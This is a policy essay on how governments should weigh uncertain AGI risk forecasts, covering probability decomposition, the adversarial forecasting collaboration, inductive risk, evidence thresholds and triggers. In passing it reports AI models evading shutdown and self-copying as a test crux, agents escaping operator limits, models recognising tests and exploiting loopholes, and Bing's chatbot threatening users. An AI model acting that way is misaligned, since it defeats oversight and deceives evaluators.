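Multiplication also magnifies error. Suppose a ministry thinks the probability of each of the three steps lies between 10% and 90%. The probability of all three then lies between 0.1% (0.1³) and about 73% (0.9³), so a ninefold range for each step becomes a 729-fold range for the result. Errors in the three estimates would partly cancel out if they were independent, but they may not be. Someone who overrates the pace of AI progress may well also overrate what AI could do to people. Analysts must also estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Otherwise, they can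 make almost any danger look negligible by dividing it into enough steps.

The average can mislead as well. If each of three steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others, there is an even chance that the combined risk is below 1%. But there is a one-in-eight chance that it is 73%, which pulls the average up to 12.5%. Bates makes this argument about real estimates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. Commenters disputed his method of averaging, and the choice of method matters. A government that has to decide once, without knowing which world it is in, has reason to use the ordinary average, 12.5% in the example, because that is the overall chance of disaster given its uncertainty.

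Estimates for separate AI risks are also hard to combine. In a 2026 study described by MIT Sloan, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current trends continued. The researchers warned against combining these estimates into one figure because the risk categories overlap.

Tokson is right that forecasters have some basis for their numbers. His method helps officials see which step they disagree about, but it cannot give them a precise figure, and he doesn't think they need one.

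### Separating ignorance from chance

Another response is to stop relying on a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3 from those three sides. But you can be sure of a star on only one of the six sides, so your Belief, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

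Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence about an AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. Belief is then C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the usual probability is C / (C + N). An expert who says 25% could mean either of two things, and a minister should react differently to each. She could mean that C is 0.25 and N is 0.75, with no ignorance, or that C is 0.001 and N is 0.003, with the remaining 0.996 being ignorance.

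Lohn applies this to two groups of forecasters, one that put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and one that put it at 25%. If both groups had a Belief of 0.0005, and the first had an N of 0.4995 and the second an N of 0.0015, the formula would give exactly those probabilities. The groups would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the forecasters for these values, so the example shows only that such agreement is possible.

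The method's results are sensitive to the analyst's assumptions. Lohn takes two hypothetical independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the experts' combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the analyst treats them as confidence that no catastrophe will happen, combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify something unknowable. He therefore mainly recommends that officials also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

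The answers to those questions would not automatically favour caution or restraint. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI will produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures, which might encourage more aggressive policies. But anything we know nothing about has a Plausibility of 100%, so a high figure means little without evidence for the danger.

None of these numbers shows what a law would achieve. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems simply to make them useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters instead answer conditional questions, such as how a particular policy would change a timeline.

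### Why the two sides did not converge

Lohn's two groups took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would become known, usually by 2030, and would change their minds. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse.

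| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
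| Median date when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said that the small changes in their estimates had little to do with the arguments they had heard. The organisers found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. (A commenter noticed an exception: the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.)

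The groups' disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to a top crux like this would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by 1.2 points.

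The deeper disagreement was over how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated analysis of arguments made on a popular podcast, also found that the dispute was mostly about causes and predictions, and only secondarily about morals.

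The study had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community chose the concerned participants. Still, the result suggests that more discussion won't produce a consensus for governments to adopt. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is at least partly such a demonstration, so they might be more worried if the study were repeated today.

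### The track record

Forecasts of AI's abilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept as a legitimate aid to policy, are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

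However, forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all the questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group was more accurate than simply assuming that current trends would continue.

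A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable because anyone can check who was right, and this is true of forecasts about AI progress. But in the tournament, participants' accuracy on questions about the next three years had almost no correlation with their views on risk over the next 75, so officials cannot settle the dispute by trusting whoever has the better record so far.

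AGI timelines have moved in both directions. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. In April 2025, three *AI 2027* authors had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031, but by that November these had moved later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Such revisions are a sign that forecasters are paying attention to evidence, but they are also a good reason not to write one year's median into law.

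Sarma and colleagues conclude in their review that AGI forecasting is an immature field. No AGI forecast has yet reached its predicted date, few people have independently tested the influential models, and AI systems quickly outgrow the benchmarks used to measure them. They rate specific dates and predictions of economic impact as weak signals. They rate as strong signals the trends in computing power and investment, and the fact that forecasts made by different methods have all moved earlier. The last signal deserves some caution because forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, as the review notes, so agreement between methods may partly reflect people listening to one another. The review is not systematic, and AI models drafted most of its text, though its human authors checked the sources.

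Rival camps can also share a mistaken forecast. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by members of both camps, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and lists policies they all support. They expected that in early 2029 the world would still look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. According to Andreas Maier, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. The same month, three computer scientists published a solution to a problem about networks that had been open for decades. In a passage Scott Aaronson quotes on his blog, they wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual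 intervention".

The forecast has not strictly failed, because mathematics needs no laboratory, people still chose many of the problems, and a human mathematician guided the AI agents that Google DeepMind used to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. But for mathematics, at least, the forecast already looks badly out of date, more than two years before its deadline. Planning around whatever both camps expect is therefore less safe than a neutral government might think, since their shared expectations included a prediction that was too conservative.

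In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people about the future of AI research, and 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) cites the 76% figure as good reason to doubt that AGI is near. That goes beyond what the respondents said, because they judged only one route to AGI and researchers might find another. Developers have since changed how they train AI systems as well as enlarging them, so even the arrival of AGI would not clearly prove the 76% wrong. Officials should not use the survey as evidence of what researchers believe now, because it records what a largely academic group thought before the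 advances of the past year and a half.

### Interested sources

Salvaggio is mainly concerned with who benefits when ministers believe AGI is coming. AI companies depend on investors, investors want to hear that each new model is a step towards AGI, and politicians with hard problems are tempted by a technology that is supposed to solve them. He advises policymakers to be especially suspicious when industry supports a proposal built around AGI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He may be sincere and could still turn out to be right, but his company also needed to raise money.

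Companies also influence the measurements. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is in the companies' private records. Even honest reports from inside the companies can be wrong. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

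The same suspicion should apply to companies that oppose regulation. A developer benefits if legislators think the danger is remote, because it is then less likely to have to pay for safety tests or wait for a licence. Self-interest motivated some of the opposition to SB 1047. A single company can benefit from telling investors that AGI is close while telling legislators that it is too early for rules.

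Researchers and campaigners have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in parts of the AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. On the other side, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

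A biased forecast can be correct, but officials can still give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check and to people who speak against their own interests. Christiano's call for developers to slow down is more telling because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments fund evaluators and forecasters who are independent of the AI companies.

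### What lasting disagreement justifies

In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord argues that when experts persistently disagree about when AGI will arrive, the right response is to spread probability over many years. Many of those experts are very unsure of the date themselves. To be confident in a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the question more clearly than you do, though that should be true about half the time. An official might instead conclude from such poor forecasts that any reasonable one is as good as another, and choose the one that suits the government's plans, as the mayor in Ord's volcano example does.

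Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's distribution, which gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would be wrong about two times in three. It would be unprepared if transformative AI came earlier, and would have neglected work that takes a decade to produce results if it came later.

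His argument is about dates and is harder to apply to the probability of catastrophe. If an official gave the two groups in the adversarial collaboration equal weight, the combined estimate would be about 10%. If the concerned group got a tenth of the weight, it would still be about 2%, far above the sceptics' 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this lets the most frightened forecasters decide the result, and nobody has a tested way to choose the weights. But giving the concerned group no weight is also a choice, and it requires being sure that all of them are wrong.

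Ord's conclusion about dates holds even if every individual forecast is poor, because honest forecasters who don't know when AGI will arrive spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. A government can reasonably refuse to assume that AGI will arrive by 2030, or that it won't arrive before 2050, as long as it prepares for both possibilities.

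## How much evidence should a government wait for before it acts?

Governments will probably have to decide what to do about AGI before researchers settle when it will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Even if an official tries to stay neutral by acting only on established science, someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough to count as established. That judgment depends partly on what would happen if it were wrong, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

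### Why the cost of a mistake matters

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is the best-known statement of the problem. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because an error could kill people, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also asked how confident the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was confident enough.

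Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a test of a sample gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A general scientific law bears on so many decisions that nobody could give a single measure of how bad it would be to be wrong about it.

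Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive for AI policy. Forecasters would estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and ministers, whom voters can remove, would decide whether that justified a licence. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and so has still made a value judgment. This is not entirely convincing, since people can believe something to a certain degree without first accepting a claim about their own belief. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She says they cannot avoid value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate their results.

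In *Inductive risk and values in science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) used studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, to show value judgments entering earlier, before anyone calculates a probability. According to *Douglas on choices and values in science*, a set of reading notes on her work, three groups examined the same slides of liver tissue from exposed rats over 14 years and got different results because they had different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard misses some real cancers and makes dioxin look safer than it is, while a loose one makes it look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation. A minister who saw only the final risk estimate would not know that anyone had chosen between these standards.

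People who test AI systems face a similar choice when an agent gets past the limits its operators set. They have to decide whether it tried to escape, took a clumsy shortcut to finish its task, or ran into a fault in the test. If they count only unmistakable attempts, they will report fewer escapes and the system will look safer. Governments commonly ask scientists to assess a risk and politicians to decide how to manage it, but Douglas's thesis, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concluded that even the assessment cannot be considered free of values.

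Rudner and his ally C. West Churchman thought that values could help determine how much evidence to demand, but that it was still wrong to accept a hypothesis because it fits one's politics (Elliott 2011). Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. An AI evaluator could do this by publishing its criteria for counting an incident as an escape and showing how the number of escapes would change under stricter or looser criteria.

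### The evidence threshold

Jeffrey's method for making decisions shows what a standard of proof assumes. Call the probability that a danger is real *p*. Let *c* be what a rule costs if the danger is unreal, and *b* what it saves, after subtracting its own costs, if the danger is real. The rule's expected value is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* is greater than

*p\** = *c* / (*c* + *b*).

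If a rule would cost 40 and save 800, in whatever units the government uses, *p\** is 40/840, and the rule is worth adopting if the danger is more than 4.8% likely. If it would save only 40, the danger has to be more than 50% likely.

No value of *p\** is neutral between the camps. A government that waits until a danger is more likely than not treats a needless rule and a missed disaster as equally bad, while one that waits until it is 95% sure treats the needless rule as 19 times worse. A government cannot avoid this choice by refusing to name a threshold, because the rules it adopts and rejects show roughly where its threshold lies.

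In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12%, so under this formula a rule has to save more than about 830 times its cost to be worth adopting. The concerned group's final estimate was 20%, which lowers the threshold to four times the cost. Many rules fall between these two thresholds, so the camps could agree about a rule's costs and benefits and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

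They could also agree about the danger but disagree about the rule, because *b* measures only the harm the rule would prevent. If companies could evade a licence requirement, or rivals abroad could catch up within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, *b* might be small even if superintelligence were extremely dangerous. But if a rule would prevent human extinction, *b* is so large that *p\** falls almost to zero. Jeffrey saw the same pattern in Pascal's wager on the existence of God. In an example he made up "for amusement", acting was rational at a probability of one in a thousand. Whether governments should act on such low probabilities when the stakes are that high is a central question about the precautionary principle.

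### Dean Ball's case for a high bar

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments should be slow to regulate AI. Yet in September 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he says he sometimes lets his guesses about AI influence his personal decisions, but needs much more confidence before recommending a policy that could affect millions of people.

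Ball's main reason for waiting is that regulation is hard to undo. A law preserves the assumptions people held when they wrote it, and he expects assumptions about AI to be wrong in ways nobody can foresee. He told Wiblin that his biggest worry is that early rules will help "bring about the world that we do not want". For example, a law aimed at rogue AI might damage open models, and he thinks society may need those models to prevent a few AI companies from becoming too powerful. He admits that open models could turn out to be a terrible idea, and sees this uncertainty as another reason to wait.

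In 2024 Ball opposed California's SB 1047 because, although he suspected that AI would soon create new biological and cybersecurity risks, he was not confident enough about when they would arrive or what form they would take. He publicly promised to reconsider if models could reason well enough to reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack, which they could not yet do. That September OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model. After a few weeks experimenting with it, Ball decided that this was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported SB 53, SB 1047's successor.

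Ball named a capability in advance and changed his mind when it appeared, which is a good answer to people who suspect that anyone asking for more evidence will always ask for more. But SB 53 is also a lighter law than SB 1047, built mainly around disclosure, so in the formula *p* had risen and *c* had fallen. His support for SB 53 therefore does not show that o1 would have persuaded him to accept SB 1047.

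The timing is less reassuring, because most of the delay came from the legislative process. The evidence Ball wanted arrived almost as soon as he had asked for it, when o1 appeared in the same month that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. California then took another year to pass a law. If AI progress is fast, a government that starts drafting only after it has the evidence may act on a danger one or two generations of models too late.

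It is also doubtful that public decisions always need more confidence than private ones. A mistaken law and a mistaken failure to pass one both affect millions of people, and multiplying *c* and *b* by the same number leaves *p\** unchanged. Ball's argument also depends on the claim that a bad law is harder to correct than a missed opportunity to regulate. A reader of his essay asked whether inaction during a critical period might also lock society into a harmful path. The reader added that Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so a government that waits may learn which policy is best just as it becomes impossible to pass. Ball does allow for exceptions, and told Wiblin that one can "definitely" argue that markets, insurance and liability would deal poorly with very unlikely catastrophes, and that governments are well placed to address them.

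### The case against waiting

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), written for governments by a large group of experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan a senior adviser, so the dilemma is not only a concern of people who want more regulation.

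Waiting for more evidence is harder to defend when the evidence is getting worse in an important respect. Bengio and colleagues say that testing AI models before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after the model is released. Officials should trust a clean test result less than they did a few years ago, even if the model is safe.

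Ord's example of the mayor who ignores a 20% chance of an eruption justifies some measures better than others. At 20%, a measure is worth taking if it would save more than five times its cost in an eruption. Marking evacuation routes almost certainly meets that standard, but moving the town may not. In the same Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then.

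Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, goes much further. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He chose this figure, which he does not claim is precise, to show that several fundamental disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that AI development should be paused now.

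One reason to take this seriously is that Irving expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence, as he told Reed (2026) in a June interview. If he is right, experience with weaker systems may be a poor guide to whether the same safety methods will work on stronger ones, and more years of reassuring experience would not settle the question. But his figure mostly reflects ignorance, which alone is not a reason to prefer a pause to other responses. A pause would delay medical advances and might be hard to enforce, so he also needs to show that its benefits would outweigh these drawbacks. His stronger argument is that officials who promise to act once the experts agree may end up acting too late.

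### Using regulation to produce evidence

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They wanted studies of marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency from developers and systems for detecting dangerous abilities early.

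*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

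They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress beside a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that five of the 17 researchers had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose, and that only a general note about unlisted affiliations was added later. The missing disclosures are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't refute it. A request for more evidence can be a delaying tactic in one dispute and sensible in another, and tobacco companies were disputing harm that had already happened to many people.

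The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these would improve that understanding. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and records of how to shut a system down.

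The threshold formula supports them on this. Suppose a duty to register costs 1 and saves 50, while a licence costs 40 and saves 800. Registration is a much weaker measure, but it is worth adopting if the danger is more than about 2% likely, compared with 4.8% for the licence. The people who gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe would still reject registration if catastrophe were the only harm it addressed, but it might also help with ordinary accidents and fraud.

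Casper and colleagues want these duties to be compulsory because lawyers often warn companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since opponents can use the documents in court. If a law requires every developer to keep such records and lets courts compare them, developers have a reason to take more care than their rivals. Critics may object that the records will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protection from it. That is fair, although process rules can become expensive too, especially for small firms, and a company that writes its own risk assessment can still make it flattering.

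The two groups have since moved closer together. Many of the original signatories published a second paper in 2025. Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that the paper focuses on how policy can help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of evidence does not stop governments from acting. The paper also acknowledges that industries have used inconclusive science to block action. The two groups now disagree mainly about what to do about licences, bans and pauses if governments have to choose before the evidence arrives.

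### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists can put a value on the chance to learn before making an irreversible decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, which people can preserve now and develop later but can't easily restore. They showed that if better information is on its way, preserving the area has extra value because it leaves both choices open. This extra value, called option value, exists even if the decision-maker doesn't particularly dislike risk.

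The prospect of better evidence can be a reason to delay a law. Suppose a rule costs 40 if the danger is not real and saves 800 if it is, and the chance that it is real is 10%. Adopting the rule permanently today has an expected value of 0.1 × 800 − 0.9 × 40 = 44. If a year of research would settle the question, a government that waited would adopt the rule only if the danger was real. The rule would then save only 600, because some of the harm would already have happened, so waiting has an expected value of 0.1 × 600 = 60. The government should wait, even though 10% is well above the 4.8% threshold at which adopting the rule today becomes better than never adopting it.

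Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If delay meant the rule would save only 300, waiting would be worth 30 and the government should act now. It should also act now if the research has only an even chance of success and failure would mean adopting the rule a year late without knowing more, since waiting would then be worth 42. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can speed it up. Irving thinks the evidence is unlikely to arrive in time, and if he is right, the usual economic argument for delay no longer applies.

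AI development can also be irreversible. A company can't recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it, and nobody could correct a successful AI takeover. Christiano calls on developers to slow down because of this kind of risk. According to Christiano and Wiblin, he wants them to gain the security and governance they would need to slow down later, when it matters most. Ball shares Christiano's aim of keeping options open, but they disagree about whether the rules or the technical progress that might close off better futures would be harder to reverse, with Ball more worried about rules.

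The evidence on that question favours Ball less clearly than he suggests. The American government abandoned its restrictions on encryption, but only after years. President Trump overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. Statutes are usually harder to repeal than executive orders, and repealing a rule does not bring back a company it drove out of business. Even so, human extinction would be permanent, while a legislature can generally repair a bad law.

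A temporary rule can therefore do better than a permanent rule or a delay. If a year of the rule costs 10 in the example, and research will settle the question within that year, adopting the rule and dropping it if the danger turns out not to be real is worth 0.1 × 800 − 0.9 × 10 = 71. This works only if the legislature actually lets the rule lapse. Ball could reply that agencies and companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it, which is a good reason to require a new vote to renew the rule rather than to repeal it.

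### Setting a trigger in advance

A government can also prepare while it waits for evidence by writing a policy now with a trigger, an agreed event or measurement that brings the policy into force. Ball's statement about reasoning models was an informal trigger. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued in 2024 that triggers are a form of evidence-based policy because no restriction applies until a model shows a dangerous ability. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or whether it ever will, might still agree on what to do if it does.

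To set a trigger, officials have to start with a harm and work backwards. If they were worried about AI that copies itself to other computers and avoids shutdown, they would identify the steps the AI would need to complete, design tests for those steps, and choose a success rate that should prompt action. It makes sense to set that rate below the dangerous level, since tests can miss abilities and models may improve between tests. Officials also have to specify the response, such as tighter security or a halt to further training, and what a developer must show to have it lifted.

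A trigger can't depend on such a test result persuading everyone. In the adversarial collaboration, this question was one of those whose answers would do the most to narrow the disagreement, yet learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. A trigger works only if people agree to the response beforehand and carry it out even if the result barely changes their estimates of the risk.

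Many governments began with a simpler measurement, the computing power a developer uses to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Compute is convenient because developers can estimate it before training finishes, and officials do not have to judge what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported these thresholds.

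The thresholds then became outdated because developers found other ways to improve their models. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities, and a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than one above it. Ball says the compute thresholds in SB 1047 were out of date before Newsom vetoed it, and he would rather regulate companies than individual models. Training compute still has some use as a measure, because more of it still improves models.

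How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules, because a mistake mainly means that some companies fill in extra forms. They also think that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. If the threshold triggered a ban, the same error could stop a harmless product or let a dangerous one through. A government could sensibly use compute to decide which developers must submit to testing, and base anything more restrictive on the test results.

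### Who decides that a trigger applies?

So far developers have mostly decided for themselves when to act. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. Most of these commitments are voluntary. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds at which a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, but have no common benchmark.

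Without a common benchmark, it is hard to say whether developers kept to their own thresholds in 2026. Each company chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it kept its promise or interpreted it to suit itself. Some evidence suggests that the thresholds affect behaviour. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But those companies could still release their products, so this is little evidence of whether a company would stop training a valuable model while its rivals carried on.

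Confidence in self-regulation had fallen by September 2026, even within the industry. The Korea Times reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at the industry's disregard for the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Days later Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for industry and government to control the pace of development together, using capability thresholds, shared standards and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Outside evaluators would have less reason to explain away a bad result, as long as the companies they inspect cannot dismiss them or withhold information.

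Even an independent evaluator will often get an unclear result, which raises the problem of inductive risk again. A trigger that applies only when tests show a dangerous ability treats models with unclear results as safe, while one that applies whenever tests cannot rule the ability out treats them as dangerous. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 used the second standard for biological weapons. Legislators should specify in the law what happens when a result is inconclusive, because otherwise whoever runs the test will decide.

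## Does uncertainty about catastrophe make a precautionary policy unavoidable?

People who say that governments cannot stay neutral about AGI often argue both that every AI policy rests on some assumption about AI's future and that policy has to be precautionary as long as nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The first claim, which the Federation of American Scientists also makes, is right or nearly right.

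Even if every policy is a bet, it does not follow that a government must choose a precautionary one, because that is a bet too. A government that requires licences is betting that the danger is real and that licences reduce it, while one that leaves developers alone is betting that the danger is small or that licences would not help. The Federation warns officials not to use uncertainty as an excuse to wait indefinitely, but also not to act as if one forecast had already come true. It suggests they ask what they would do if they turned out to be wrong, which a cautious government needs to answer as much as a permissive one does.

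Uncertainty about catastrophe justifies a precautionary measure only if catastrophe is a realistic possibility, the measure would make it less likely or less severe, and this protection outweighs the measure's drawbacks. People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the last condition, because it depends on how much weight a government should give to the worst outcome.

### Weak and strong precaution

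A precautionary principle allows or requires protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* discusses two standard examples. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. In the stronger Wingspread statement of 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

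The strictest version of a precautionary policy forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its supporters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, that this would stop the development of transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology brings some risk.

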